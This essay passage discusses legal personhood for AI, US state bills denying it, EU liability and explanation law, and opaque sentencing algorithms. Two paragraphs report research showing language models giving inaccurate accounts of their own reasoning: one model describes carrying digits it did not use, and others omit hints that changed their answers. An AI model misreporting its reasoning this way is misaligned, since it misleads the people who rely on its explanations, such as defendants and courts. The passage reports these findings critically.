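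The contrast is less sharp than they suggest. In the hospital case, the law presumes a human lapse that nobody can find. People also designed the delivery robot, trained it and sent it onto the pavement. The causal chain from their acts to the accident is longer, and none of them chose the shortcut, but this seems a difference of degree.

Brożek and Jakubiec say that behind a legal person "there always is some human being". The Whanganui River, which they mention themselves, is a better test of this claim. The river can flood a farm without any human act causing it. Human guardians act in the river's name, but they do not cause its floods. So the claim is false if it means that everything a legal person does traces back to a human being.

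The river example shows that a legislature can create a working legal person without persuading anyone that it has intentions. This does not refute their thesis about legal agents, because the river is mainly what lawyers call a legal patient, a holder of rights and protections.

The bundle theory of personhood allows for such cases because it treats personhood as a cluster of separate rights and duties. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) contrasts it with the orthodox theory, on which a legal person is anything that has legal rights or duties. On the bundle theory, a legislature could give the delivery robot a single duty, to pay for injuries out of an insured fund, with a human trustee to manage the money. Courts could enforce that duty, which would make it law in action. Brożek and Jakubiec could fairly reply that the robot would be a legal façade, like a corporation, and not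 an agent that answers for its own acts. Their argument is strongest against blaming or punishing machines, and much weaker against making a machine the legal source of compensation.

### A prediction about people

Brożek and Jakubiec argue that people ascribe responsibility through folk psychology, which at present leaves machines out. They present this claim as descriptive and conceptual, not normative, and do not say that machines lack some quality that an agent ought to have, such as reason or the capacity to suffer. They also allow that this could change. People once treated animals, rivers and volcanoes as actors, and robots may one day become "full-blooded moral and legal agents", although Brożek and Jakubiec thought in 2017 that this was far off.

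This makes the paper's conclusion more modest than its wording suggests. They write that machines "cannot be granted the status of legal agents", but they also say that a legislature could technically grant it. They are predicting that such a law would fail if passed now. Waltermann calls this an unanswered empirical question, and her guess is the opposite. She thinks people readily explain a machine's behaviour by its goals and beliefs, and that the law itself influences how people see the world. If she is right, a statute that made robots responsible might help to create the attitudes it depends on.

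In the United States, by contrast, lawmakers in twelve states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems personhood, declare them non-conscious or both, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. It lists four states where such bills have passed: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Idaho's 2022 law provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood", along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota's place on the list is doubtful because, as Liebman points out, its lawmakers removed the ban before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person". In Tennessee, the most recent of the four, the legislature had passed its bill by April 2026, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026), and AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) records that the governor signed it.

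More such laws may follow. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, reports that Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and criticises such laws as premature and too categorical. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator has proposed a law that would deny AI personhood and stop anyone from using AI to avoid criminal liability. The second provision addresses the kind of abuse that Bryson and her co-authors feared.

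These votes fit Brożek and Jakubiec's view that the public would not accept machines as legal agents. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Brożek and Jakubiec similarly compared Mr Y to a car or an iPhone. But Maynard also said, in Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, that people were trying to marry AI companions and asking whether the systems were sentient. He wants a law partly because he thinks some people have begun to see machines differently.

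Little of this matters for the pedestrian yet, because under liability law her claim is still generally against the people and companies behind the robot. Ziemianin (2021), in *Civil legal personality of artificial intelligence. Future or utopia?*, notes that the civil liability rules predate AI, but legislators have started to adapt them. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, she could claim against the robot's manufacturer without proving carelessness, but she would have to show that the robot was defective.

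## Does he think the law should worry about black-box algorithms?

In 2017, Brożek and Jakubiec asked whether a machine could be held responsible for what it does. In 2023, with Furman and Kucharzyk, they asked whether people should accept a machine's ruling when nobody can tell how or why the machine reached it. Writers on AI call this the black-box problem. Brożek and colleagues think this worry conflates four problems: opacity, strangeness, unpredictability and justification. They dismiss opacity and justification but take strangeness and unpredictability seriously.

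Their example is an algorithm that helps judges sentence repeat offenders. It takes in information about the offender's life and crimes, along with more records of other repeat offenders than anyone could read in a lifetime, and proposes a sentence within seconds. It may have found that highly intelligent offenders without permanent jobs are more likely to reoffend, and lengthened the sentence for that reason without anyone in the courtroom knowing.

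### Judges are black boxes too

Brożek and colleagues reply to the worry about opacity by comparing the algorithm with a judge. The programmers know how the algorithm looks for patterns, but not which pattern produced a particular sentence. Psychologists are still trying to work out how a judge's mind finds patterns at all. Brożek and colleagues hold that most human decisions are unconscious and simply appear in the mind, which makes the mind more opaque than the algorithm. Since people accept judges' decisions anyway, they argue, opacity cannot be what really bothers people about algorithms.

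Nešpor (2024) makes a similar comparison in *Automated Administrative Decision-Making*, writing that neuroscientists still cannot say how the brain works, yet human brains discovered penicillin and created the law. But he wants officials to disclose some information about their systems, an approach he calls "qualified transparency".

The comparison with human judges is fair, but it does not show that opacity is harmless. Judges have to hear both sides, publish reasons and face appeals, and these rules make sense because nobody can inspect a judge's mind. An equally opaque algorithm would need safeguards too. The offender also wants to know which pattern added months to his sentence, and the programmers do not know.

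Brożek and colleagues concede that people with a stake in a decision should have an understandable, if simplified, description of how the algorithm works. They may not learn much from it. Gryz and Rojszczak (2021), in *Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals*, describe a song recommendation system that used 185 features and averaged the predictions of five algorithms, resulting in a model with over 1,000 decision trees. An engineer could describe the method in a page, but a listener who read it still wouldn't know why the system had picked one song rather than another.

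### Does anybody know how a language model works?

The claim that people know how algorithms work is harder to defend for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Engineers know how they train a model, but they do not write the procedures it learns, so researchers have to discover those afterwards.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

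This partly supports the comparison with judges. Researchers can record every number inside a model, change one and run the model again, which nobody can do with a judge. But knowing how the algorithm learns explains little about how it decides, so they have to study the finished model much as biologists study an organism.

### Strangeness and surprise

Brożek and colleagues think folk psychology, rather than opacity, explains why people are uneasy about algorithms. People readily say that a judge believed the offender was dangerous and wanted to protect the public, so her decision seems transparent even though her mind is not. An algorithm seems to be doing something that, according to folk psychology, only people with minds and free will can do. Brożek and colleagues therefore expect algorithms to stay strange, although cars and mobile phones did not.

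The 2017 forecast left room for robots to become agents one day. By 2023 Brożek, Jakubiec and their co-authors were more pessimistic. They doubted that people could see a vital decision as genuine if they knew a "soulless" algorithm had produced it. Seeing it that way would take a change of worldview that they call "difficult if not impossible to imagine".

The later paper puts more weight on the inborn side of folk psychology. But it relies for this on a 2004 book by the psychologist Paul Bloom, which was already available in 2017, and it offers no new evidence about how people see machines. An inborn habit of telling physical causes from intentional ones does not determine which kind people will see behind a talking machine's behaviour. The forecast also depends on people understanding how the algorithm functions. If language models are as poorly understood as Lindsey's work suggests, people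 may find it easier to see them as making decisions.

Unpredictable decisions are a problem whether a person or a machine makes them. Brożek and colleagues imagine a needlessly complex algorithm that adds whole numbers up to 100 and has been right several million times. Nobody would question it, because it gives the expected answers. People want certainty, and unexpected results make them uneasy. But the point of using machine learning is to find things that people would miss, so it will surprise them more as it works better.

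They treat this mainly as a fact about human emotions, but there are also good reasons to distrust a surprising sentence. A sentence can't be checked the way a sum can, so a judge would have trouble telling whether a surprising one came from a real pattern in the records or from a mistake in them.

### Reasons that come afterwards

On the traditional view, a judge's decision is justified because she reached it in logical steps from the rules and facts. An algorithm that found its answer in a mass of old cases would fail this test. Brożek and colleagues, relying partly on Haidt's model of moral judgment, argue that human judges fail it too.

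Haidt's best-known example is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, use two kinds of contraception and come to no harm. Most people immediately say it was wrong and then look for a reason. They mention the risk of a disabled child or emotional damage, which the story rules out, and when they run out of reasons they often stick to their verdict anyway. Haidt concludes that people usually reason like a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge looking for the truth.

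If judges find their reasons after deciding, it seems unfair to reject an algorithm for doing the same. On this view, a decision should be judged by whether anyone can defend it with acceptable reasons (ex post justification), not by how it came about.

Judges rationalise, but that does not make rationalising good enough. Still, there is a respectable argument for separating a decision from its origins. A theorem that a mathematician guesses in a dream is still acceptable if the proof is sound. But a proof rules out the opposite answer, whereas good reasons for one criminal sentence may not rule out another, because legal rules often allow a range.

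Haidt also thinks that people seldom argue themselves out of an intuition, but that somebody else's argument can give them a new one. That is a good reason to have appeals and courts with several judges. It also suggests that a machine's reasons would be most useful if people could challenge them.

### A machine that argues backwards

Brożek and colleagues sketch a system with two parts, modelled on this picture of the mind. They report no tests of it. Applied to a repeat offender who has pleaded guilty to a planned burglary, it might work like this (the sentencing rules and all the figures are invented):

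1. The intuitive module, a machine-learning system trained on past cases, proposes 30 months in prison.
2. The rational module contains the legal rules, written in a logic that allows for exceptions. It starts from 30 months and works backwards, looking for rules and facts that would support that sentence. Burglary starts at 18 months. An earlier conviction adds up to 6 months, planning adds up to 3, and a guilty plea takes off 3. The most these rules can support is 24 months, so the search fails.
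3. A feedback loop sends the case back. In one version it simply rejects the 30 months, and the intuitive module has to propose something else. In the other, the two modules adjust the sentence and test it again until they find one that works.
4. At 24 months the search succeeds. The court receives the sentence along with its reasons: the earlier conviction, the planning and the plea.

Because the loop rejects decisions without adequate reasons, the system does more than produce excuses. The loop also makes the system less surprising. The drawback is that the 30 months might have reflected something important that no judge had noticed, and the rational module rejected it because it did not fit the existing rules.

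### Good reasons for a biased sentence

Suppose another burglar has the same record, planned his crime in the same way and also pleaded guilty, but has a steady job. The intuitive module outputs 18 months for him. The rational module can justify that sentence too, by adding 3 months for the earlier conviction and nothing for the planning. The unemployed man gets 6 months more because he is out of work, but employment appears in neither set of reasons.

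Nothing in the feedback loop would catch this, because each sentence is lawful on its own. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the consumer organisation BEUC, argues more generally that people cannot detect errors or discrimination without insight into how a decision was made.

A prejudiced judge can do the same thing, and Brożek and colleagues say that the law need not demand more explanation from algorithms than from people, at least when the algorithms perform no worse. But it is hard to judge whether an algorithm performs worse when there is no agreed correct sentence. A biased algorithm could also affect more cases than one prejudiced judge, because a court system might use it everywhere.

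A better reply for them would be that an auditor could give the algorithm the same burglary case twice, changing only the man's employment status, and see whether the sentence changed. Nobody can run that test on a judge, and it doesn't require understanding how the algorithm works. Gryz and Rojszczak similarly propose checking algorithms for statistical fairness and certifying them. The two-part system would need such a test as well as its feedback loop, and the test would miss some cases, such as when the algorithm inferred unemployment from an address.

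Appeals raise a related difficulty. According to *The Problem of Opacity* (2020), appeal courts look for errors in the reasons a judge discloses, and failing to give reasons can itself be a ground of appeal. The two-part system does give reasons, which an appeal court could review. Szot (2025) goes further in *Algorithm in the Structure of Administrative Decision-Making*, arguing that a court reviewing an official's decision must be able to reconstruct the official's motives, or it cannot tell whether the decision was arbitrary. He points to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm using undisclosed criteria wrongly flagged thousands of families as possible fraudsters, and neither they nor the courts could see why.

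If Haidt is right, nobody can fully reconstruct a judge's motives either, but a judge who gives reasons can be held to them in the next case. In the burglary example, the rational module gave planning a weight of three months for one man and none for the other. For its reasons to constrain later decisions as a judge's do, the module would have to compare them across cases, and the proposal does not include that step.

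A language model could write more persuasive reasons than a set of logical rules, but that would not solve this problem. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. A defendant who read such reasoning could easily be misled about what had counted against him. Brożek and colleagues recommend judging explanations by psychological criteria such as understanding and trust, which is risky because a false explanation can produce both.

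In a 2019 article, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand directly, instead of relying on after-the-fact explanations of complex ones. One of her examples predicts whether somebody will be arrested again from a few rules about age, sex and earlier offences. She reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used. With a model like that, the burglar could read the rule that counted against him. Brożek and colleagues agree with her that explainability may not be "the holy grail", but they do not think the law should always insist on a simple model. Their position makes most sense where a complex model is clearly more accurate. If Rudin is right, a court may gain nothing by using an opaque model in sentencing.

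A Wisconsin judge consulted COMPAS when sentencing Eric Loomis, who appealed. The company that made COMPAS treated its workings as a trade secret, a source of opacity that the comparison with minds leaves out. Porębski (2024), in *Institutional black boxes pose an even greater risk than algorithmic ones*, argues that this kind of secrecy is especially dangerous in courts because it can make even the simplest model opaque.

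### What European law asks for

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice explained what this right means in a case described in SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment.

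The Court held that the customer was entitled to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither the algorithm itself nor a list of every computational step would be enough. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The same kind of test would reveal the burglar's six extra months. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

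The word "actually" is awkward for ex post justification. Reasons that the rational module found afterwards might show that a decision was lawful, but the customer would not learn from them what had been done with her data. Brożek and colleagues draw this distinction, since they want the module to look for justifications, not explanations. Their general description of the algorithm would help, but the Court's ruling concerns the individual decision.

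The GDPR leaves criminal proceedings to a separate directive, so the burglar could not rely on it, but the EU's AI Act might help. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on most types of high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The annex includes the administration of justice, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes, so it would probably cover a sentencing tool.

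Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it is unclear how far people can rely on it yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 but did not change Article 86. A defence lawyer could argue that the right already exists because the list in Annex III does. The other side could answer that no system on the list is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The amended Act gives some support to the second argument, because it generally exempts high-risk systems already in use before that date unless their designs later change significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make the systems intended for them comply, so a court that bought its sentencing tool early might have several years before it had to comply fully.
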